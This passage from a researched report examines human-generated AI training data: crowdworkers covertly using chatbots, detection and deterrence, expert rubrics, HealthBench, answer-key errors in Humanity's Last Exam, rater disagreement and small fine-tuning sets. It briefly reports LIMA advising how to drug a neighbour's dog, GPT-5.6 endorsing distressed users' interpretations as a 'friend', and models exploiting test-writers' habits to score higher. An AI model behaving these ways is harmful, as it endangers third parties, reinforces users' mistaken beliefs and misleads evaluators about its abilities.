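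The drawing experiment is a poor guide to paid annotation. The children already enjoyed drawing, but few people rate chatbot answers as a hobby. The effect also appeared after the rewards had stopped, and contractors expect to keep being paid. Snow and colleagues' tasks were extremely fragmented, yet the pooled labels were good. Volunteers also choose their own subjects, so a developer who needs 5,000 comparisons of tax advice can't count on sites like Wikipedia or Reddit to supply them. Santy and colleagues themselves know of no data-collecting game in machine learning that has lasted.

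A comparison of two platforms gives a better test, because it holds the task and the pay constant. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, in the summer of 2025, paying $1.25 and requiring the same approval rating on both. They flagged 83.7% of participants on MTurk as probable users of language models, compared with 8% on Prolific. Doubling the survey's length on Prolific at the same hourly rate made no significant difference.

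Pay and fragmentation can't explain the gap between the platforms, because they were the same on both. The gap more likely comes from who gets onto each platform. About 41% of MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may point to coordinated accounts, while nobody on Prolific did. Santy and colleagues are therefore probably right that design matters, but this evidence favours checks on who joins over efforts to make the work more enjoyable. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a more direct test, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, which separates the effect of pay on who enters a survey from its effect on how people behave during it.

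### Annotators who use language models without saying so

When a worker pastes in a chatbot's answer, the requester gets machine-generated data labeled as human. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave an early estimate of how often this happens. They paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on human summaries from an older study, then applied it to the 46 new ones. It classified 46% as machine-written at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 33% at a cutoff of 98%. With so few summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%. The task was also tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the result is not a good estimate for crowd work in general.

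Later figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* that 34% of the Prolific users they surveyed said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. This is the share of people who had ever done so, and it is a poor guide to the share of answers written with a model's help. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article on the same study, reports that about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used such help sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. Most often they wanted help putting their thoughts into words. Many also used a model when they found the instructions unclear, a problem requesters can fix.

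Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a model. More than half excluded such answers, and others labelled them or analysed them separately, but six kept them in the data without any special treatment. The other 56 researchers may have received no such answers or may have failed to notice them. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported model-written answers more often, at 60%. Since 38 of the 100 had used crowdsourcing to train machine-learning models, some of this text has probably reached training sets.

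Commercial developers have the same problem. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. According to internal documents, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors, and one contractor said "tons" of people had been caught. Mercor, a company that had hired two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. A dismissed contractor told Cox that they had felt no joy in the work and had needed "a little boost", one case that fits Santy and colleagues' account of motivation. The contractors were anonymous and nobody gave a rate, so the article can't show how common the practice is.

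Another of Cox's sources, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, and simple arithmetic mostly supports that view. If 2% of raters always picked the worse answer and everyone else judged correctly, 2% of the labels would be wrong, and the reward gap between closely matched answers would shrink by about 4%. Hidden test items would also quickly expose a rater who always picked the worse answer, since even someone guessing would get half of them right. A group of raters who all favoured the same kind of bad answer would do much more damage.

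### Why detection fails

General-purpose detectors of machine text have performed poorly on this kind of work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the detector GPTZero ten summaries written by ChatGPT, and it identified six. According to the documents Cox obtained, OpenAI's contractors who review other contractors' work may not use such tools because the tools are unreliable. The reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern, and must not tell suspects what gave them away.

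The signs people use to spot model use may mislead them. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen model use, 63.6% had noticed an AI-like style and the same share had noticed unusually fast work. In Xu and Malkin's experiment, however, suspected users took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A filter for fast answers would have missed many of the suspected users.

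Xu and Malkin found keystroke records more useful. They flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted to using a model. Asking for the shape of a red ball also helped, because 80% of the suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". But Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used a model, so they couldn't calculate an error rate for any of these signs. Checking for pasted text also misses people who retype a chatbot's answer.

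When few people cheat, even a very accurate check can produce a large share of false accusations. Prolific says that its check, which looks at more than 15 behaviours, wrongly flags 0.6% of honest answers. Suppose that 2% of answers come from models, which is the share of participants Xu and Malkin flagged in their longer Prolific survey. Even if the check caught all of these, about 23% of the answers it flagged would be honest. A requester who withholds pay because of these flags will punish many honest workers.

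Programs that complete whole surveys without a person seem to be a smaller problem so far. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on any other platform. Most of the flagged respondents behaved more like older scripted bots than like language models. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outside researchers have no way to check the detector.

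### What deterrents achieve

About a month after their first study, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried to prevent model use as well as measure it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they gave 720 Prolific workers the same kind of summarising task under nine conditions. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries.

| Request to workers | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
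|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect: use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct: don't use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers directly not to use a language model, and also putting an obstacle in their way, cut estimated use by almost half. Images are less of an obstacle now that chatbots can read them. Workers' own admissions were also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the most reliable signs admitted to using a model.

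Deterrents can also make the data worse. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers not to use a model, the summaries that still looked human kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. In Xu and Malkin's survey, disabling copy and paste on MTurk lowered suspected model use from 83.7% to about 30%, but 29.4% of the participants answered open questions with a bare "yes" or "no" or wrote something irrelevant. Some had apparently tampered with the survey page to get round the block. A polite request on Prolific looked more promising. None of the 50 participants who received it were suspected of using a model, compared with four of the 50 who didn't, though with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

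Prolific advises researchers to design studies in which an honest answer takes less effort than opening a chatbot. The advice fits what survey participants said about unclear instructions, but it is hard to follow for the long, difficult comparisons that developers now need.

### Scoring workers without an answer key

A preference label is usually just a click on one of two answers, so it has no writing style for a detector to examine. Agreement between workers doesn't expose copying either, because two people who copy from the same chatbot will agree with each other. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) address this with a form of peer prediction, a way of scoring workers by how well their answers predict other workers' answers. The requester first has a language model label the same items. The method then gives credit only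 for agreement that the model's labels can't explain:

1. Group the items by the model's label.
2. Within each group, find how often the worker and a peer give the same answer to the same item.
3. Find how often the worker's answer to one item matches the peer's answer to a different item in the group. This is the agreement to expect if neither of them had looked at the particular item.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first and average over the groups.

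Suppose the model prefers answer A in 100 pairs. Two careful people both choose A in 60 of these pairs and both choose B in 20, so they agree on 80% of the pairs. They disagree on the other 20, and each chooses A in 10 of them. Each therefore chooses A 70% of the time, and their answers to different pairs match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A worker who copies the model chooses A every time. That worker matches a careful peer 70% of the time, whether their answers are to the same pair or different pairs, so the score is zero.

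Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toxicity label from MTurk and on 10,461 preference comparisons from Prolific. They replaced some real workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a real worker scores higher than a cheater, averaged over many mixtures of cheaters. The figures in brackets are the 10th percentile, which shows how each method performs on unfavourable mixtures.

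| Labels | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene | Older peer prediction | With the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The gain is small for toxicity but large for preferences, where the older methods sometimes did worse than chance. Dawid–Skene is often still better when all the cheaters answer at random or always give the common label.

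The method's strongest guarantee covers every kind of cheating, but only if copied labels are nearly independent of one another once the requester's own model labels are known. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition fails in practice, because separate runs of the same model were still correlated. A weaker condition did hold when the requester and the cheaters used the same model, but a requester seldom knows which model workers are using. Under the weaker condition, the method can handle workers who either judge an item honestly or copy the answer, but not those who blend their own opinion with the model's. The experiment also treated all the original workers as honest, though some may not have been.

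An honest worker who agrees with the model on every pair also gets a score of zero, so the method can't distinguish this person from someone who copies the model's labels. Both sets of labels are worth the same to the requester, though, because the model could have supplied them.

### When machine help does no harm

If a label is correct, it may not matter how the worker produced it. In the 2023 Prolific experiments, summaries that looked machine-written kept 40.1% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31.2% for those that looked human-written. By this measure, requesters who only wanted good summaries did better when workers used a model. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 120 researchers answered a question about workers using machine help. About half could think of cases where some help would be acceptable, most often for polishing grammar. Fourteen said it never was, and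 some of them argued that there is no reason to hire a crowd if a model's output is good enough.

The case for tolerating crowdworkers' use of language models is strongest where the requester can check the result independently, for instance by running code. It is weaker where accuracy depends on combining several workers' answers. If five people all copy answers from the same model, which is right 90% of the time, their majority vote is also right 90% of the time. Five independent annotators who are each right only 80% of the time would reach 94.2% by majority vote. The copied votes are also unanimous, so the wrong labels look like the most reliable ones in the dataset.

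A worker who checked the model's answers carefully might do better than either. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of the suspected model users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of the other participants, so a requester shouldn't count on workers to be that careful.

Requesters who collect preferences and opinions are paying for the workers' own judgement. If workers copy their answers from a chatbot, a reward model trained on those answers learns to predict the chatbot's choices, and the developer, who believes the data is human, has no reason to check for this.

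## Domain experts

Developers now want models to draft contracts and advise on drug doses. Few crowdworkers can tell a good answer from a bad one in such work, so pooling their answers doesn't help, and developers have turned to lawyers, doctors, programmers and scientists.

### Why developers hire professionals

By early 2025, people in the industry worried that progress would stall, according to a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't dependable enough for much real work. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs and gives the right output, so models could improve by trial and error. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have since paid professionals billions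 of dollars to create such tests by writing down what counts as good work.

A written rubric can also be reused to score every new answer the model writes to the same prompt, whereas a preference label applies only to the two answers being compared.

### What experts produce

Experts still write model answers, which the industry calls golden outputs. Some also explain each step behind the answer, in the style of a chatbot reasoning to itself, to give the model an example of the method as well as the result. Others write "stumpers", requests that current models get wrong. One worker told the Verge reporter that these are much harder to write than they sound.

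Annotators can also grade a model's reasoning one step at a time. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had labellers mark about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these marks picked a correct solution out of a large batch for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. Annotators who label each step can flag a solution that reaches the right answer by a faulty argument, but they have to read every line.

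Simulated workplaces take the most effort to build. The data company Mercor organises lawyers, bankers or consultants into teams that role-play a real team in their profession, with email, calendar and chat. Each team writes a hundred or more files about one piece of business, such as whether an invented mining company should move into data centres. Another team then looks for tasks that a model fails in this simulated workplace, and writes answers and detailed rubrics for them.

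The experts often don't know what their work is for. Managers refer only to "the client", and contracts forbid workers who learn the client's name from telling even their colleagues. This secrecy can make the data less suited to its intended use. For example, a lawyer has to guess how much to explain if they don't know whether the readers will be other lawyers or tenants facing eviction.

### From a rubric to a training score

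Suppose a parent writes that a three-year-old swallowed some paracetamol tablets an hour ago but seems fine, and asks whether to wait. A doctor writes five criteria and assigns points to each. The model being trained generates four answers, and a second model marks which criteria each answer meets.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call a poison line or emergency service now | +10 | yes | no | yes | yes |
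| Explains that liver damage can follow hours of seeming well | +5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Says to keep the packet and estimate how many tablets are missing | +3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Uses short, plain sentences | +2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Says to make the child vomit | −8 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Total | | 17 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

The score S is the total divided by the highest possible total, here 20, so the answers score 0.85, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

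advantage = (S − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The group mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.27, which gives advantages of 1.15 for A, −1.61 for B, and 0.23 for both C and D. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, so it encourages D, which tells the parent to make the child vomit, as much as C, which is short but safe.

Every criterion in this rubric is medically sound, but the points are badly set. A penalty of −8 probably looked severe to the doctor, but an otherwise complete answer can still score well despite it. If the penalty were −16, D would score 0.20, which is below the new group mean of 0.34, and training would discourage it. The rubric can also fail because of an error by the grading model. If the model overlooked the sentence about vomiting in answer D, D would score 1.00, the highest score in the group.

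Two doctors who agree completely about the medicine could still train different models if they assign different point values. Few doctors have had any practice in choosing these values, and the effect of a value depends on answers that the model hasn't written yet.

### HealthBench

OpenAI used the same format on a large scale in HealthBench, a test of medical answers that it released in May 2025. For this test, 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries between them, wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, many of them generated by language models. The rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to check whether an answer meets them.

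Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation each, but 34 recur across many. For these 34, OpenAI had several physicians judge whether answers met the criteria, and used their judgments to check the grader, GPT-4.1. Its decisions matched the physicians' with a macro F1 of 0.71, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and on which guessing would score about 0.5. In five of HealthBench's seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians better than the average physician matched the others. This is good evidence that the grader can stand in for a doctor, but it also means that doctors often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion that other doctors had helped to choose.

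OpenAI also had physicians write answers. Without help from a model, they scored well below the leading models. They could improve answers by models from September 2024, but not answers by models from April 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the physicians wrote shorter answers, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Still, it helps explain why developers now pay doctors for their criteria more than for their answers.

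### Wrong answers in expert-written questions

A rubric or answer key can also be wrong. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions with contributions from nearly a thousand specialists. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI systems for science, reported an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own research agent to check the answers against the literature, had human experts review a sample, and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers.

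One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, each lasting milliseconds, and theory predicts it would be a solid at room temperature. FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which didn't require reviewers to fully verify an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

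The exam's organisers responded with their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported disagreement with about 18% of the answers. This figure is not directly comparable with FutureHouse's, which counted conflicts with published research rather than with a reviewer's opinion, but it is still high for an answer key. The organisers argued that such disagreement was normal for tests at this level, and that physicians had often disagreed in HealthBench too. That defence is reasonable for contested medical judgements, but not for questions the literature can settle, such as the one about oganesson.

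The way the organisers chose the questions probably made the problem worse. They accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong. A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key also counts as having failed, so such questions nearly always pass this filter. If a share e of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail a share f of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the accepted questions is

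e / ( e + (1 − e) f ).

If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys at the start, the share of wrong keys among the questions models fail is 10% when models fail half of the sound questions, 34% when they fail a tenth, and 72% when they fail one in fifty. The experts are equally careful in all three cases, and the share rises only because the models have improved.

The same arithmetic applies to the stumpers that data companies buy for training. A wrong answer does more harm in training than in a test, because it penalises the model for being right. Checking has to become stricter as models improve, but workers described it becoming less strict.

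### Pay, time and revenue

Mercor's recruiters offered one writer copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. Some specialists earn $150 an hour or more, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The highest figure is in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). By comparison, the Outlier contractor in the previous section mostly earned $17 to $20 an hour for general rating work.

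Nearly every worker who spoke to the Verge reporter said that requirements grew during a project while time limits and pay shrank. One retail specialist's limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, after which she turned to chatbots for help. A scriptwriter read his instructions with the tracking software switched off and finished slow tasks unpaid, because he feared that managers would remove him from the project. Hiding work in this way makes tasks look shorter in the company's records than they are, so a manager who uses those records to set the next limit will set it too low.

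Pay is only part of what the developer spends. Contractors receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. At $45 an hour, a task of three and a half hours costs about $158 in pay, so at that share the developer would spend about $236. In 2008, Snow and colleagues got about 840 labels for a dollar. But a rubric is worth more than one label because it can be reused. If training scores 160 answers with it, each score costs about $1.50, plus the cost of running the grading model.

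*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, by Weinberg and Hornstein, cites financial documents showing that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Annualised figures, which project a recent period over a full year, are higher because the company is growing so quickly. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, gives an annualised figure of more than $2 billion for June, and the research firm Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October. Reuters reported that Mercor's main competitors, Surge AI and Scale AI, had 2024 revenue of more than $1 billion and $870 million respectively, but those figures are too old to show which company leads now.

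The number of people who work on Mercor's platform each week is a better guide to how much expert labour is available than the size of its network. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the network has more than five million experts who get paid to train models. Two thirds of the revenue for the first half of 2026, split among five million people, would be about $82 each over the six months. Mercor also told the Verge reporter that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, and the same amount split among them would be about $525 a week each. The five million figure probably counts everyone who has signed up.

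Applicants are plentiful. The job site Handshake found in August 2025 that job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Mercor's gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030, which would leave 44 cents of each dollar of revenue for contractors and all other direct costs. Mercor expects growth and a different mix of business to raise the margin, though lower pay would also raise it.

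### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

This spending is based on the assumption that experts can consistently tell good answers from bad ones. Jafari and colleagues tested the assumption in mental health. They wrote 90 messages describing symptoms at different levels of severity and directness, and collected an answer to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing differences. Each then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

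The table shows the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist's ratings and for the average of all three. A correlation below 0.40 counts as poor under the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues follow.

| Quality | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
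| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The psychiatrists disagreed about every subject, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the ratings from their mean on a five-point scale. It ranged from 0.461 for answers about ADHD to 0.602 for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, a difference of about a seventh of a point. The researchers stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but answers about suicidal thoughts scored 0.598 and those about self-harm 0.566, both slightly below the figure for hallucinations.

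Interviews after the ratings suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about the user. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A required only that it suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more training wouldn't remove the difference.

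The evidence for this is strongest on boundaries, where A's average was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. C's interview explains the gap well. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), as one would expect from someone applying a strict rule that almost no answer met. Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but this adds little because it is only slightly above C's overall rate.

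C also gave the highest scores of the three raters for severity and likelihood of harm, above 4.7 on both. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the answers as more dangerous as well as less helpful, but they describe 1 as the worst score and 5 as the best on every quality. If so, C considered the answers less harmful than the other two raters did, and C's ratings don't reflect one consistently strict philosophy.

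The design also made disagreement more likely, because Jafari and colleagues chose the psychiatrists for their different specialties and theoretical orientations. The four models probably gave mostly acceptable answers, and an intraclass correlation falls when the items are similar, even if the raters are just as careful. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was inconsistency within one person. It also can't separate a philosophy from one person's habits, since only one psychiatrist represents each philosophy. Jafari and colleagues accept much of this, and describe the result as proof that such disagreement can occur in a careful study. Three raters are enough to show that, but not how common the disagreement is among psychiatrists or how many philosophies there are.

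How much this matters for training depends on how developers use the ratings. If C is always a point stricter than A, that difference disappears when each psychiatrist only compares one answer with another. But if a developer trains a safety filter on a fixed cutoff, A's and C's ratings would let through very different answers. Comparisons wouldn't help much on boundaries, because C would call about 85% of randomly chosen pairs a tie.

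### Where trained raters agreed

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied a similar kind of text and found much better agreement on some questions. They had GPT-5.6 answer posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice, responding to each in its default manner, as a friend and as a therapist. Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme coded 60 of the answers for nine behaviours in three groups: soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame). The raters first marked whether a behaviour was present, then how strong it was. Volunteers from Prolific without clinical training used a simplified version of the scheme.

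| Behaviour | Agreement, trained raters | Agreement, lay raters | Share found by lay majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas for the trained raters and intraclass correlations for the lay raters, but the two statistics are usually close with this weighting. The last column counts cases that both trained raters had marked as present.

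Training thus seems to have made a large difference, and it also mattered for a behaviour that users may not notice. GPT-5.6 endorsed the person's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often when it answered as a friend than when it answered as a therapist. Lay raters found the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A developer who collected only their preferences would therefore have no reason to reduce the endorsement, even though it could strengthen a distressed person's mistaken belief about a friend or partner. Chi and colleagues note that agreeing with the user can also be appropriate, so the developer would still have to decide how much agreement to allow.

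The two studies don't establish that counsellors agree and psychiatrists don't. The counsellors came from the same programme, which could give them shared habits as well as shared skills. Chi and colleagues also deliberately included answers with high and low levels of endorsement, which makes agreement easier to reach. With only 60 answers, the range of uncertainty for agreement on endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

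The difference in what the raters had to decide probably still matters. The counsellors reported whether an answer did something, such as offering another interpretation. The psychiatrists judged how well an answer performed, which requires a view of what a chatbot ought to do. The boundaries scale could instead have one item asking whether the answer says it comes from an AI and another asking whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about how many points each is worth, but the developer could see that disagreement and would have to settle it openly.

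### Whether experts can write down what they know

Splitting a judgement into criteria works only if experts can say what they are judging by, and the business-proposal study by Lin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they can. Nine experts scored patent-based proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then had to predict each expert's exact scores on new proposals.

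Without any information about the expert, the model correctly predicted between 2% and 34% of the scores, depending on the expert. Training on a few of the expert's own scores improved accuracy a great deal for some experts, including one for whom it rose from 9% to 46%. Even the best method still predicted more than half of each expert's scores incorrectly. Qualities that can be judged from the proposal itself were easier to predict than those that need outside knowledge or depend on values.

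Written criteria mostly lowered the model's accuracy, by more than 13 percentage points in the worst case, and adding the experts' explanations of example scores did no better. The experts' unspoken standards may not be the only cause, because the method made small changes to the model's weights, and a written rule may not survive this. The experts had also described general standards for a quality such as innovativeness. A rubric for a single prompt is much easier to write, because the expert can see the specific problem and name the facts that a good answer must contain.

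### Where expertise makes data more reliable

Experts improve the data most on questions where other experts, given enough time, would reach the same answer and could show why. Examples include drug doses, legal deadlines, reaction mechanisms and errors in a proof. Experts also seem to help with recognising behaviour that untrained readers miss, such as endorsement in a comforting reply. They are better informed than crowdworkers about how cautious a chatbot should be or how original a business idea is, but they may well disagree with each other. Hiring more experts gives the developer a better idea of how opinion is divided, but the developer still has to choose between the different views.

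Experts' answers need checking even on factual questions. Developers can ask a second expert to answer each question without seeing the first expert's answer, then have the two use the literature to resolve any differences. This would raise the price of a rubric from about $236 to nearly $500 at the rates above, but it would probably have caught many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam.

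## Researchers who write and label their own data

Contractors and outside experts have to work out from written guidelines what a developer means by words such as "harmful" or "complete". The researchers who wrote the guidelines already know, so they sometimes write or label the examples themselves.

Researchers who label their own data can easily change the guidelines. Suppose a researcher is collecting requests that a model should refuse and finds one about opening a locked door, which the definition of "harmful" doesn't settle. The researcher can decide, add a sentence to the definition and correct the earlier labels the same afternoon. With contractors, the researcher would have to issue new guidelines, train the contractors again and pay a second time for the old items. Researchers also don't earn more by finishing an item sooner. But they have deadlines, and they usually want their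 method to work, which gives them a stake in the result that contractors lack.

Few researchers have time to write thousands of examples. Röttger and colleagues found that authors wrote most of the hand-written safety datasets themselves. They also report that datasets of up to 1,000 entries tend to be author-written tests of one narrow aspect of safety. The smallest has 40 prompts. A few writers will think of a limited range of situations, and if they share a misconception, nobody else checks their labels. Researchers' mistakes can also spread to the labels of contractors they hire. Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's contractors partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, so a contractor who rightly disagreed with a researcher would have looked less reliable.

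### LIMA and the case for small sets

To test how well a model could perform with a small fine-tuning dataset, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data or reinforcement learning.

The researchers wrote both the prompt and the answer for 200 of the 1,000 examples. Another 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers' own examples made up only about a tenth of the text, while wikiHow articles made up almost half. The researchers wrote their answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question first. Their idea of a good answer also shaped the rest of the set, because they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

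Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of models available in April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA did better than Alpaca 65B, which started from the same LLaMA model but was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set had only 13 examples of full or partial refusals. In the test, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA gave guidelines for using a sedating antihistamine.

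Zhou and colleagues took the overall result as support for their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Some smaller experiments were consistent with it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, but making the filtered set up to 16 times larger did not raise it further. ChatGPT assigned these scores, which may not reflect differences in accuracy. In another test, adding 30 multi-turn conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

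Most later developers have used larger training sets. Olmo 3's supervised set is more than 2,000 times as large, and much of it is worked solutions in mathematics and code. Such data may teach skills as well as style. LIMA mostly measured which chat answers people preferred, so its results provide little evidence about how many examples a skill requires. Olmo's developers didn't report a 1,000-example version for comparison, so their choice of a larger set is only indirect evidence against the hypothesis.

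For *ALMA* (2024), researchers expanded 5,000 prompts into 100 million by repeatedly showing a model three to five of the originals as a pattern for a new one. Drawing from these at random would have given too much weight to common requests, so the researchers sorted them into a million clusters of similar prompts. In each round of training, they took one unused prompt from each of, for instance, 50,000 clusters. This agrees with LIMA's finding that variety matters, but it suggests only that a few thousand prompts may be enough to generate a training set, which may itself need to be much larger.

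### When the same people write the training and test data

Writers have habits, which may include making the correct option in a multiple-choice question the longest because it needs the most qualification. A model can learn this habit and use it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and relies on the habit for the rest, where it gives the right answer with probability h. Its score is

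k + (1 − k)h.

If the writers of a test with four options per question tend to make the correct option the longest, choosing the longest option might be right 70% of the time. On a second test by new writers without that habit, the same strategy would be right only 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

| | Original writers' test | New writers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A knows 40% of the answers and has learned the habit | 82% | 55% |
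| Model B knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest | 70% | 70% |

The original test ranks the worse model first. Setting aside a random part of the data for testing, as researchers often do, wouldn't expose this problem, because the habit appears in both the training and test data.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for this effect in three datasets with records of who wrote each example. Crowdworkers wrote the examples, but a few of them wrote most of the data, as happens when researchers write their own. In MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. In OpenBookQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions based on a scientific fact, and in CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions linking everyday concepts.

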